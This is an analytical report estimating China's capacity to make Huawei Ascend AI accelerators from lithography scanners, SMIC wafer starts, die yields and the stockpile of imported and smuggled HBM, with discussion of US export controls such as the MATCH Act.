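The calculations so far assume that all scanner time goes to advanced logic, but most of it must go to other chips. Chinese fabs also use immersion scanners for mature chips, such as those in cars and household electronics, and for DRAM, including the dies CXMT makes for HBM. If a tenth of the 90 scanners' time went to advanced logic, the middle estimate would fall from 340,000 wafers a month to 34,000. No public source shows whether a tenth is too high or too low.

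The buyer's name suggests how a scanner will be used, but not reliably. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were under American restrictions at the time of sale, about a quarter of its sales to China. Not all of those companies make advanced logic. YMTC, for example, makes flash memory. Conversely, the House Select Committee on the CCP describes SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn as parts of Huawei's chip network, but the Commerce Department did not restrict them until December 2024, so their earlier purchases would have counted as sales to unrestricted firms.

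Common ownership makes it easier to move production between companies. One investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controls SwaySure, Pengxinxu, Pengxinwei and SiCarrier. Pengxinwei is an advanced logic fab linked to Huawei, and SiCarrier is trying to build Chinese replacements for foreign tools. CXMT has a similar arrangement with its sister company Changxin Jidian, and the two firms support each other's work. All five toolmakers supply Changxin Jidian, which was not under restrictions when the committee reported.

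Some of SMIC's fab buildings are linked, so wafers can travel between a line that makes advanced chips and a neighbouring building that officially makes older ones. A scanner sold legally for the older line can therefore expose a few layers of an advanced wafer without being transferred. Even with accurate sales records, an analyst who assigned that scanner entirely to older chips would underestimate SMIC's advanced capacity.

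Machines can also be resold after they arrive. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends that toolmakers sell only to final users, notify the Commerce Department of exports and fit equipment with location tracking. Until such measures are in force, a safe upper bound has to count every immersion scanner in the country, whoever bought it. With a fleet of 300, one reading of "several hundred", the middle assumptions give about 1.1 million wafers a month, over 130 times what Huawei would need for 1.6 million dies at a 20% yield.

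### Upgrades to installed machines

China can also get more from the scanners it already has. The American Enterprise Institute says Chinese companies have upgraded legally imported machines to make chips beyond the machines' intended range. The most useful improvement is in overlay, which is how accurately one exposure lines up with the previous one. Small misalignments between the exposures of a multipatterned layer can ruin a die. Better overlay lets the same number of scanners produce more working chips without any new machines appearing in the trade figures.

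Upgrades can also increase speed. Upgrading every scanner in a fleet of 90 from 275 to 330 passes an hour would add 20% to capacity, the equivalent of 18 more scanners. An upper bound that assumes the highest speed already accounts for these upgrades, but a middle estimate does not.

In December 2024 the US government restricted software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multipatterning. The American Enterprise Institute calls the rule a speed bump and cites reports that Chinese engineers are writing such software themselves.

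### Chinese-made scanners

If China could make its own immersion scanners, ASML's figures would no longer cover the whole supply. A Chinese government roadmap from 2015 called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. But in October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China still had no commercially viable DUV machine. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the domestic equipment market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, but mostly by selling other kinds of equipment.

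Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary, has reportedly built a working prototype of an immersion scanner, which SMIC is testing. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the scanner was designed for 28-nanometre chips, and SMIC is trying it with multipatterning at 7 nanometres and possibly 5. Another Chinese firm, Shanghai Aishengna, will reportedly supply five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

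The 25 Chinese scanners would add only about 8% to an imported fleet of 300, even if each were as good as ASML's. But if they managed only a quarter of the output assumed in the middle case, they could still expose about 23,000 wafers a month, almost three times what Huawei needs for 1.6 million AI dies at a 20% yield.

It is much less certain whether they can do this at 7 nanometres. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median date of 2035 for a viable Chinese scanner capable of 7-nanometre production. That forecast and the reported deliveries could both be right, because a company can deliver machines that work well enough for coarse layers or trials many years before a fab can rely on them for its finest layers. Even a mediocre domestic scanner could help by taking over coarse work and freeing an ASML machine for advanced chips, but China already has so many ASML machines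 that freeing one more adds little for now.

Optics are a major obstacle. ASML buys its lenses, mirrors and illuminators from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively cease to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. China has no equivalent, though another SiCarrier subsidiary, ZETOP, makes advanced optical machinery. Light sources are also difficult to replace. ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in California, which gives the US government some legal control over Dutch machines.

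A scanner also needs resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, and a track, the machine that applies and develops the resist. Chinese fabs buy much of both abroad. Tokyo Electron is a leading track maker, and the main resist suppliers include the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and JSR. A SiCarrier subsidiary called Cornerstone began making lithography chemicals in China in 2022.

Photoresist imports could provide a second check on the scanner count. Every lithography pass uses photoresist, whether the scanner is Dutch or Chinese, and most resists keep for only months, so a fab cannot store many years' worth. If China still imports nearly all of its immersion resist, the import volume would limit the total number of passes. That total would include passes for mature chips and memory, as the scanner count does, and the check would weaken as Chinese suppliers like Cornerstone grow.

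### The MATCH Act

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would try to end China's access to new immersion scanners and to repairs. The March 2026 draft covers all immersion scanners regardless of performance, which would remove the distinction between the NXT:1980i and newer models. It also covers the tools that make the vertical channels in HBM. Only existing foreign-owned fabs in China could still receive this equipment.

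The ban on servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. It would apply to nearly all equipment subject to American law at fabs that make advanced chips and at any facility connected with Huawei or several other named Chinese companies.

Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, Washington would apply its own controls to their machines, using its jurisdiction over American parts and technology. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The law would expire after five years.

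American Compass, a conservative think tank, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, and that a stronger version is in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by the Office of Senator Banks, had predicted that step in July. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills and would soon release the text. Until the text is released, it is uncertain whether the MATCH Act will survive, and in what form.

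The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc). The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then raised the matter directly with Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

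ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. The House Select Committee on the CCP disagrees, arguing that Beijing already gives its toolmakers top priority and that they may be unable to absorb more money. The committee is probably right about funding, but Dassen's argument seems stronger on whether fabs will adopt the tools. A new Chinese scanner needs a fab willing to run it, accept the losses and help fix the faults, and SMIC has much less reason to do that while it can buy ASML's NXT:1980i.

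#### Effects on output

A ban on sales alone would do little to reduce Chinese AI chip production for several years, because China's existing fleet of scanners is much larger than AI chips require. It might first cause stockpiling, a risk the draft mentions. At the 2024 rate of 90 a year, China could buy 37 more scanners in the 150 days allowed for diplomacy, or 59 if officials used the extension.

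A ban on servicing is the greater threat. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this on site, according to the American Enterprise Institute. How fast they would deteriorate without it is unknown. If, for illustration, a fleet of 300 lost half its output every year, capacity under the middle assumptions would fall from 1.1 million wafers a month to about 35,000 after five years, when the law would expire. If China reserved all of that for AI chips, it would still have four times what it needed for 1.6 million dies at a 20% yield, but too little for the 10 million that Patel and colleagues' forecast implies.

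This example may be too generous to China. The finest layers need the most accurate alignment, so a poorly maintained scanner could become useless for 7-nanometre work while still printing older chips well. But Chinese engineers would learn to do some of the maintenance, and a fab could take parts from less important machines. If Beijing protected its AI production, output of older chips would probably fall first. The House Select Committee on the CCP recognises this danger to global supply and suggests that governments could still allow servicing for some existing lines that make older chips.

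#### Effects on visibility

An effective ban would simplify one part of estimating Chinese capacity. The imported fleet would stop growing, and past sales would give its approximate size. Any later increase would have to come from upgrades, smuggling or domestic scanners.

The ban would also cut off some of the best information about how China uses the fleet. ASML's engineers work on the machines inside the fabs, so the company can know far more about where the scanners are and how heavily the fabs use them than anyone could learn from its published sales. A fab that moves a scanner would normally want the manufacturer's help to reinstall and recalibrate it, and the bill counts both as servicing. After a ban, a scanner could move from a mature fab to an advanced one without anyone outside China knowing.

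The bill would replace part of this information by requiring American officials to give Congress a yearly list of the Chinese facilities it covers and the companies that own or operate them. If Congress made the list public, it would help analysts decide which fabs to include in a count of advanced capacity, but it would not show how many scanners each fab had running.

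## From wafer starts to working logic dies

China's scanners could expose a far larger number of advanced wafers than its fabs seem to start, so the number of 7-nanometre-class wafer starts sets a tighter limit on logic die production.

### What SMIC publishes

SMIC processes both 8-inch and 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers and reports its total capacity every quarter in "8-inch equivalents". It counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of the smaller ones, according to its *2026 Interim Report* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had capacity for 1,116,800 8-inch equivalents a month and used 97.3% of it, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. That capacity is equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month.

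The accounts also divide revenue by region, wafer size and product type. For the second quarter, SMIC (2026) attributed 78% of its wafer revenue to 12-inch wafers and 17% to smartphones. It does not break revenue down by process node or include a category for data-centre chips, so readers cannot tell where Ascend dies are counted. An executive quoted in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* said SMIC does not describe any of its facilities as "advanced".

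SMIC's published total capacity still allows a weak check. It grew by the equivalent of about 17,000 12-inch wafers a month between the first and third quarters of 2026. If SMIC added capacity for 15,000 advanced wafers a month during 2026, either that capacity made up much of the year's growth or the published total leaves it out.

### Estimates of advanced capacity

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. SemiAnalysis had earlier expected nearly 50,000 in 2025, with new capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that industry sources had told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that SMIC itself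 was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025.

Newer estimates are much lower. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites a February 2026 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 wafer starts a month for everything from the 28-nanometre class down. The 7-nanometre lines would account for only part of that.

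The gap comes partly from different methods. SemiAnalysis tracks equipment purchases and the construction of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where fabs process wafers. An analyst can use these to estimate how many wafers a fab could process with all its tools installed and working. Nikkei relied on people in the industry, who described current output. A new line can have enough tools for 45,000 wafers a month but process far fewer while engineers are still setting up the tools and correcting faults. One person quoted by KrASIA said the quality and quantity of output were still the main bottleneck.

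This probably does not explain the whole gap, because demand is strong and SMIC has a strong incentive to run working lines at full capacity. The SemiAnalysis figures are the right ones for an upper bound, but Nikkei's figure should get at least as much weight in a forecast of actual output.

### Fabs outside SMIC

Huawei's own fabs do not appear in SMIC's accounts. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cite reports that fabs they believe to be Huawei's could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That looks too optimistic, because two of the Huawei-linked companies, Pengxinwei and Dongguan Guangmao, were still building pilot lines and development capacity in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Pilot lines are for getting a process working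 and usually make few wafers.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is another source of capacity. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7-nanometre-class processes, N+2 and N+3, to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Huawei has also given Hua Hong technical help. Hua Hong should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, which is a significant addition if the base is 20,000 wafers a month but a small one if it is 60,000.

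Adding up capacity company by company risks counting the same tools twice. CSIS's sources said that two Huawei-linked chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought American etching, deposition and inspection tools after telling the sellers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. They then sold equipment to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. A national total that included both SiEn and Pensun's original purchases and SMIC's expanded lines would count the transferred equipment twice.

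### Dies per wafer

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

N ≈ π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and S is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

The compute die in the Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or about 665 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. For a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 106.3 − 25.8, or about 80 candidate dies, at that size and 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143, for the 400-square-millimetre die in the Ascend 950. A real wafer holds slightly fewer, because the saw needs space between the dies and the outermost rim is unusable.

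### How many of the dies work

If defects land on the wafer at random, the probability that a die has none is:

Y = exp(−D × A)

D is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre, and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Because yield falls exponentially with die area, the same defect density ruins a far larger share of large dies than of small ones.

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows D, but we can estimate it from reported yields. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite a February 2025 Financial Times report that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40%. TrendForce adds that this was double the yield a year earlier and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. A 40% yield on a 665-square-millimetre die implies a D of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre.

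Epoch AI uses an example that implies a much dirtier process. It assumes that Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, a die of 137 square millimetres, has a yield of 70%. That works out at 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The formula then gives these yields:

| Die | Candidates per wafer | Yield at 0.14 | Yield at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020, 137 mm² | 459 | 83% | 70% |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 143 | 57% | 35% |
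| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 80 | 39% | 18% |

Other reports fall on both sides. Wccftech's *Mizuho* relays an estimate of about 30% for SMIC in 2025 from an analyst at the Japanese bank. CSIS's sources gave 20%. A late-2024 report summarised by TrendForce gave 20% for the 910C but 50% for the 910B. If each figure is the fraction of working dies, the implied defect densities are:

| Reported yield | Relayed by | Implied defects per cm² |
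|---|---|---|
| 910B, late 2024: 50% | TrendForce | 0.10 |
| 910C, late 2024: 20% | TrendForce | 0.24 |
| SMIC 7-nanometre, early 2025: 20% | Zafar | 0.24 |
| 910C, February 2025: 40% | Tsai and Li | 0.14 |
| SMIC, 2025: 30% | Wccftech | 0.18 |
| 910C, Huawei's target: 60% | TrendForce | 0.08 |

These figures cannot all measure the same thing. The 910C contains two dies of the type used in the 910B, so the die yield cannot be 50% for one product and 20% for the other. Perhaps the 20% was the chance that two dies taken at random and the package joining them all work. Two dies with a 50% yield would both work 25% of the time, and packaging losses could bring that down to about 20%. If the Financial Times' 40% also measured whole packages, the die yield would have been about 70%. That matches Epoch AI's assumption for a phone chip a fifth of the size, and seems too high for SMIC in early 2025.

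It is also unclear whether the figures include dies that Huawei can sell with faulty cores switched off. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* calls a total yield as low as 20% doubtful, since production would then make little financial sense. The 910B die appears to have 25 AI cores. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 18% of the dies would be perfect. If the cores cover half of the die, 33% of dies would be saleable with one bad core allowed, and about 42% with several allowed.

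So the low and high estimates may both be right. CSIS's 20% was for fully functional chips, which matches the 18% of perfect dies at Epoch AI's defect density, and the Financial Times' 40% could be the share of usable chips. About 40% is a better middle estimate than 18% for counting 910C accelerators, whatever the true defect density.

The 18% also depends on extrapolating from a small die to a large one, and the simple formula probably exaggerates the difference in yield. Defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. A standard formula that allows for this is Y = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α set to 2, a 70% yield for a phone chip implies 26% for the 910C die. Epoch AI assumed the 70% yield to illustrate why stacking large dies is hard.

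None of these reports covers the Ascend 950, which uses N+3 rather than the 910C's older N+2. Ahmad and Wagner examined N+3 in a newer phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and found wires in the lowest metal layer 32.5 nanometres apart from centre to centre. That is 19% closer than in N+2 and too fine for double patterning, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning, which adds steps and leaves less room for misalignment. A defect density measured on N+2 may therefore be too low for the 950.

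### From wafers to accelerators

Patel and colleagues use 20,000 wafer starts a month as the most that Ascend would need from SMIC in their baseline scenario. Over a year that is 240,000 wafers. If all of them carried 910C dies, they would hold 19.2 million candidates. The table shows how many two-die accelerators this supply could support, before packaging losses:

| Accelerator | Defects per cm² | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per year |
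|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.14 | 32 | 3.8 million |
| Ascend 910C | 0.26 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Ascend 950 | 0.14 | 82 | 9.8 million |
| Ascend 950 | 0.26 | 51 | 6.1 million |

CSIS calculated that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would be enough for 400,000 910Cs a month, which also implies 80 candidate dies per wafer.

Patel and colleagues' claim that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month" cannot be right as written, because that many wafers hold only 1.6 million candidate dies before any are lost to defects. They probably meant millions per year, which fits both defect densities.

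Their forecast of enough logic for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 is possible but demanding. Meeting it would take more than 10 million good dies, which means about 26,000 wafer starts a month at 0.14 defects per square centimetre, or 59,000 at 0.26. The higher figure would use almost all of the capacity they expect SMIC to have in 2026. Making that many dies from 20,000 starts a month would require a 52% yield, well above any reported for the 910C.

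Because Huawei shrank the die, the same wafers can supply 2.6 times as many 950s as 910Cs at the lower defect density and 3.6 times as many at the higher one, although the die area fell by only 40%. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise predicts that smaller dies and advanced packaging will give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes. The gain in computing power is smaller because a 950 counts for fewer H100-equivalents than a 910C. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, switching to the 950 gives about 1.6 times as much computing power per wafer.

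### Who gets the wafers

At current yields, phone processors are a better business for SMIC's advanced lines than Ascend AI chips. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a wafer of Kirin 9020s produces about 320 working chips, while a wafer of 910C dies produces enough dies for 7 accelerators. Patel and colleagues say Ascend therefore gets a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity, but that this could change quickly.

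Phone sales put a rough limit on how much capacity phones can absorb. Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions a year. If it needed 40 million processors, at 320 per wafer, they would take about 10,400 wafers a month. How much that leaves for everything else depends on which capacity estimate is right:

| Total advanced wafers per month | Left after phones | 910Cs per year at 0.14 | 910Cs per year at 0.26 |
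|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei's ceiling) | 9,600 | 1.8 million | 0.8 million |
| 45,000 (SemiAnalysis, end of 2025) | 34,600 | 6.5 million | 2.9 million |

With 45,000 wafers a month, logic dies would be plentiful even at the poor yield. With 20,000, the worst case would supply about enough dies for the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted for 2025, and other AI chip designers would want some of those wafers too. Logic could then constrain production, at least for chips with dies as large as the 910C's.

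In SMIC's accounts, phones' share of wafer revenue fell from 25.2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 14.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and phone revenue fell from roughly $530 million to $440 million. This is consistent with SMIC moving advanced wafers from phones to AI chips, but it may simply reflect weaker orders for the many cheaper phone components that SMIC makes on older processes.

Huawei has some freedom to move further in that direction. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still order processors from TSMC, so China would not run short of phones if Huawei made fewer. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that TSMC was still making Huawei's server processors and network switches for shell companies. If that supply stopped, Huawei would have to move those chips to SMIC, where they would compete with Ascend for wafers.

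Cambricon is the main rival for the AI share. Its chips are popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance, and Ahmad and Wagner expect both Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, to benefit as more fabs learn SMIC's processes. The Ascend 950 also competes for capacity with Huawei's own Kirin 9030, since both use N+3. Lines that can run only N+2 cannot make either chip, so the capacity available for the 950 may be well below the total for all 7-nanometre-class chips.

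### The dies from TSMC

A count of wafers made in China leaves out the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo after American rules ended Huawei's own orders in 2020. Sophgo paid about $500 million for the wafers, or about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues count. Government sources told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies, which is compatible with the 2.9 million figure. SemiAnalysis also mentions a rumour that Huawei was still receiving wafers through a different company, but could not verify it.

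SMIC would need about 92,000 wafers to make 2.9 million good dies of this size at 0.14 defects per square centimetre, or 204,000 at 0.26. The purchase was therefore equivalent to about five to ten months of production at 20,000 wafer starts a month.

Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out within nine months of September 2025, or by about June 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei uses up its stockpiled components during 2026. SemiAnalysis's shipment figures are roughly consistent with this. Most of the 507,000 units it counts for 2024 were single-die 910Bs, and 653,000 of the 805,000 for 2025 were 910Cs. The units from both years contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies in total. If a fifth of the packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. If all of those came from TSMC, only 100,000 to 400,000 of the 2.9 million would have remained at the start of 2026.

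But SMIC was also making dies, so Huawei's die bank may have been much larger than that. Patel and colleagues' forecast of SMIC's 2025 output comes to about 2.5 million dies. Adding these to the TSMC dies and subtracting those Huawei used leaves 2.6 to 2.9 million at the end of 2025. Their other estimate is that the year's logic supply was enough for 370,000 more units than they expected Huawei to assemble, which implies a surplus of at most about 740,000 dies before packaging losses. By either estimate, Huawei could keep assembling 910Cs from stored dies after the TSMC dies ran out, if it had enough memory.

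Huawei's internal projections for 2025 and 2026 include dies already in inventory as well as its own yield estimates, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. If the 2026 target of 1.6 million dies comes from those projections, SMIC could meet it with fewer than 1.6 million new dies. Estimating wafer starts from the full target would then overstate how many wafers SMIC makes for Huawei.

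## Counting down the stockpile of imported memory

Huawei can use its stored logic dies only if it has memory to package with them. Through 2025, most of that memory came from the stockpile of South Korean HBM, and that stockpile limited Ascend production more tightly than scanners or wafers did.

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron together make 97% of HBM wafers, according to Grunewald and Akula (2026) in *High-Bandwidth Memory*. HBM has few uses outside AI accelerators and supercomputers, so the share of China's HBM that goes to AI chips is close to 100%.

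Legal sales also ended on a known date, so after that only smuggling could add to the stock. The stock is usually estimated at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if no package fails. That maximum covers all years combined, so it doesn't depend on estimates of how many chips Huawei made in any one year.

China's requests in trade talks are further evidence that memory was scarce. Patel and colleagues report that China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Negotiators may simply have asked for what they thought they could get, but the request is consistent with China having more logic dies than it had memory for.

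### The controls of December 2024

American officials signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, according to Grunewald and Akula. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. Most of the buyers wanted HBM2E, then two generations behind the most advanced HBM, according to Asia Times. Patel and colleagues say Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers.

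The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* on 2 December 2024. It took effect the same day, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with its HBM controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that these were the first US limits on HBM sales to China as a whole. They apply to Samsung and SK Hynix because both companies use American equipment to make their memory.

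The rule defines HBM by its bandwidth density, the data a stack can move per second divided by the area it covers. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. Some older HBM, with a density below 3.3, can still go to China on strict conditions, but CSIS notes that the buyer may not use it in AI chips.

CSIS lists HBM2E, the main type of memory in Huawei's stockpile, among the types banned by the controls. Patel and colleagues instead describe the controls as covering only more advanced memory, in which case Huawei could have kept buying HBM2E and there would be no cut-off date to count from. A rough calculation supports CSIS's listing. The eight stacks in a 910C move 3.2 terabytes per second, or 400 gigabytes per second each. A stack of that generation covers about 110 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 3.6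 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

Some HBM still enters China legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would normally approve licences for companies in China whose headquarters and parent companies are elsewhere. HBM that appears in Chinese import records after 2024 therefore may not have gone to Huawei.

### How much China bought

Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. Adding other suppliers and shipping methods brings their total to 13 million.

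Grunewald and Akula's figures also add up to 13 million stacks, but they attribute all of them to Samsung. They say that Huawei and Baidu got 6 million before the announcement, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month after it. The 6 million may include stacks from other suppliers. The matching totals are weak confirmation, since both may come from the same data.

SK Hynix could have supplied at most 1.6 million stacks, about 12% of the total, according to Patel and colleagues' figures. Its contribution was probably smaller, because some of those stacks may have been Samsung stacks that reached China indirectly. Grunewald and Akula also describe SK Hynix as the lesser source, and the teardown of a 910C found memory from both companies.

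Stan reports that Samsung and SK Hynix both say they comply with export rules, and that SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Samsung also said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions began. These statements can be true even though Korean memory is inside Huawei's chips. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, who passed the memory on. Those customers could buy HBM legally until the end of 2024.

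### Epoch AI's countdown

Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumes that every stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and that 80% of packages work. It then subtracts the memory in the chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025:

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
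| Memory in 300,000 working 910Bs, at four stacks each | 1.2 million |
| Memory in 610,000 working 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 4.9 million |
| Total used, including failed packages (6.1 million ÷ 80%) | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough to assemble 350,000 910Cs. If 80% of those work, Huawei gets 280,000 more accelerators.

The whole calculation reduces to one formula, where h is Huawei's share of the stockpile and y is the packaging yield:

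remaining 910Cs = (13 million × h × y − 6.08 million) ÷ 8

Yield matters in two ways. If more packages work, Huawei wasted less memory on the chips it has already made, and it will also get more chips from the memory it has left. The table shows how many more 910Cs Huawei could make under different assumptions:

| Huawei's share | 70% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield | 100% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
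| 70% | 40,000 | 150,000 | 260,000 | 380,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 | 540,000 |
| 90% | 260,000 | 410,000 | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| 100% | 380,000 | 540,000 | 700,000 | 870,000 |

Raising both assumptions from 80% to 90% doubles the remainder, and lowering both to 70% almost eliminates it. The remainder is so sensitive because it is the difference between two much larger numbers, 10.4 million and 7.6 million. A 10% error in the original 13 million changes it by 37%.

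A strict upper bound has to use the 870,000 in the bottom right corner, which is three times Epoch AI's estimate. Even that figure assumes Huawei makes only 910Cs. The single-die 910B needs half as much memory, so Huawei could make twice as many from the same stock, though with about the same total computing power.

The formula also implies that Huawei needed at least 58% of the stockpile to make the chips that Epoch AI subtracts, assuming an 80% packaging yield and no other source of memory.

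#### Which chips used the stockpile

Epoch AI subtracts 910,000 units and estimates 2025 production at 800,000, so it counts only about 110,000 units from 2024 against the stockpile. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024. Epoch AI therefore treats the other 400,000 or so as made with memory from outside the 13 million stacks.

This makes sense if Chinese companies bought the whole stockpile in the last few months of 2024, as Epoch AI says they did. But Reuters reported heavy buying from early in the year, and Grunewald and Akula date the purchase of 6 million of the stacks to before December. Huawei could easily have used some of those in chips it shipped during 2024. If all 400,000 units were 910Bs made with stockpiled memory, Huawei would have started 2026 with only enough left for about 80,000 910Cs. If some of the units were 910Cs, it would have had even less.

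A smaller remaining stockpile would agree better with Patel and colleagues, who expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. It would also explain why Huawei did not make more chips that year, when Patel and colleagues estimated that the supply of logic dies was enough for another 370,000 units. If Huawei ended the year with 2.8 million spare stacks, something other than memory must have stopped it from assembling most of those units. It may have lacked packaging capacity or deliberately saved memory for 2026, but a smaller stockpile is a simpler explanation.

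The countdown is also partly circular. Epoch AI's production figures for 2025 are close to Patel and colleagues' forecast, which assumed that HBM limited production. Subtracting Epoch AI's figures from the HBM supply therefore cannot independently confirm how much memory was left. It would be better to subtract an estimate of 2025 production based on sales or installed servers.

### Smuggled memory

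The American ban covers HBM sold on its own. If a package contains both memory and a processor, and processing is its main function, officials apply the rules for processors instead. A package with a weak enough processor can therefore be exported legally, however good its memory is.

In 2025 SemiAnalysis alleged that companies were using this gap to supply China. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was reportedly shipping HBM2E to Faraday, which designs chips for other firms. Faraday then had SPIL, a packaging company, put the memory in a package with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die. Grunewald and Akula describe the memory as only loosely attached, so that workers in China could remove it easily.

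SemiAnalysis raised the matter privately in late January 2025 and later published it. By September, CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue had returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believed the trade through the two companies had stopped. They warned that smugglers could be using other routes.

#### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates smuggling by taking the two companies' revenue above a normal baseline and converting it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It assumes Huawei receives 80% of that memory.

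The estimated amount of memory smuggled in 2025 is enough for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory that year and saved the same amount of its stockpile for 2026, which raises the number of 910Cs it could make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. The estimated smuggling for 2026 is enough for another 80,000 accelerators, all of them the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

Working backwards from these figures with an 80% packaging yield gives excess revenue of about $450 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2026. Those amounts are plausible for a smuggling operation. The largest American smuggling case of 2026 concerns an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China, according to Fortune (2026).

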